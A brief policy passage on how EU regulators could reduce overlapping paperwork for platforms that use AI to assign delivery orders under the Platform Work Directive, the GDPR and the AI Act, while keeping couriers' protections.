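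Employers in Europe face overlapping laws. A delivery platform that uses AI to assign orders may have to explain the same system under the Platform Work Directive, the GDPR and the AI Act, each with its own definitions and authorities. Regulators could reduce the paperwork by accepting one description of the system and one risk assessment for all three, which would save employers money without affecting workers' rest. Exempting employers from two of the laws would work less well, because none of the three alone protects a courier's hours, personal data and right to contest a dismissal.
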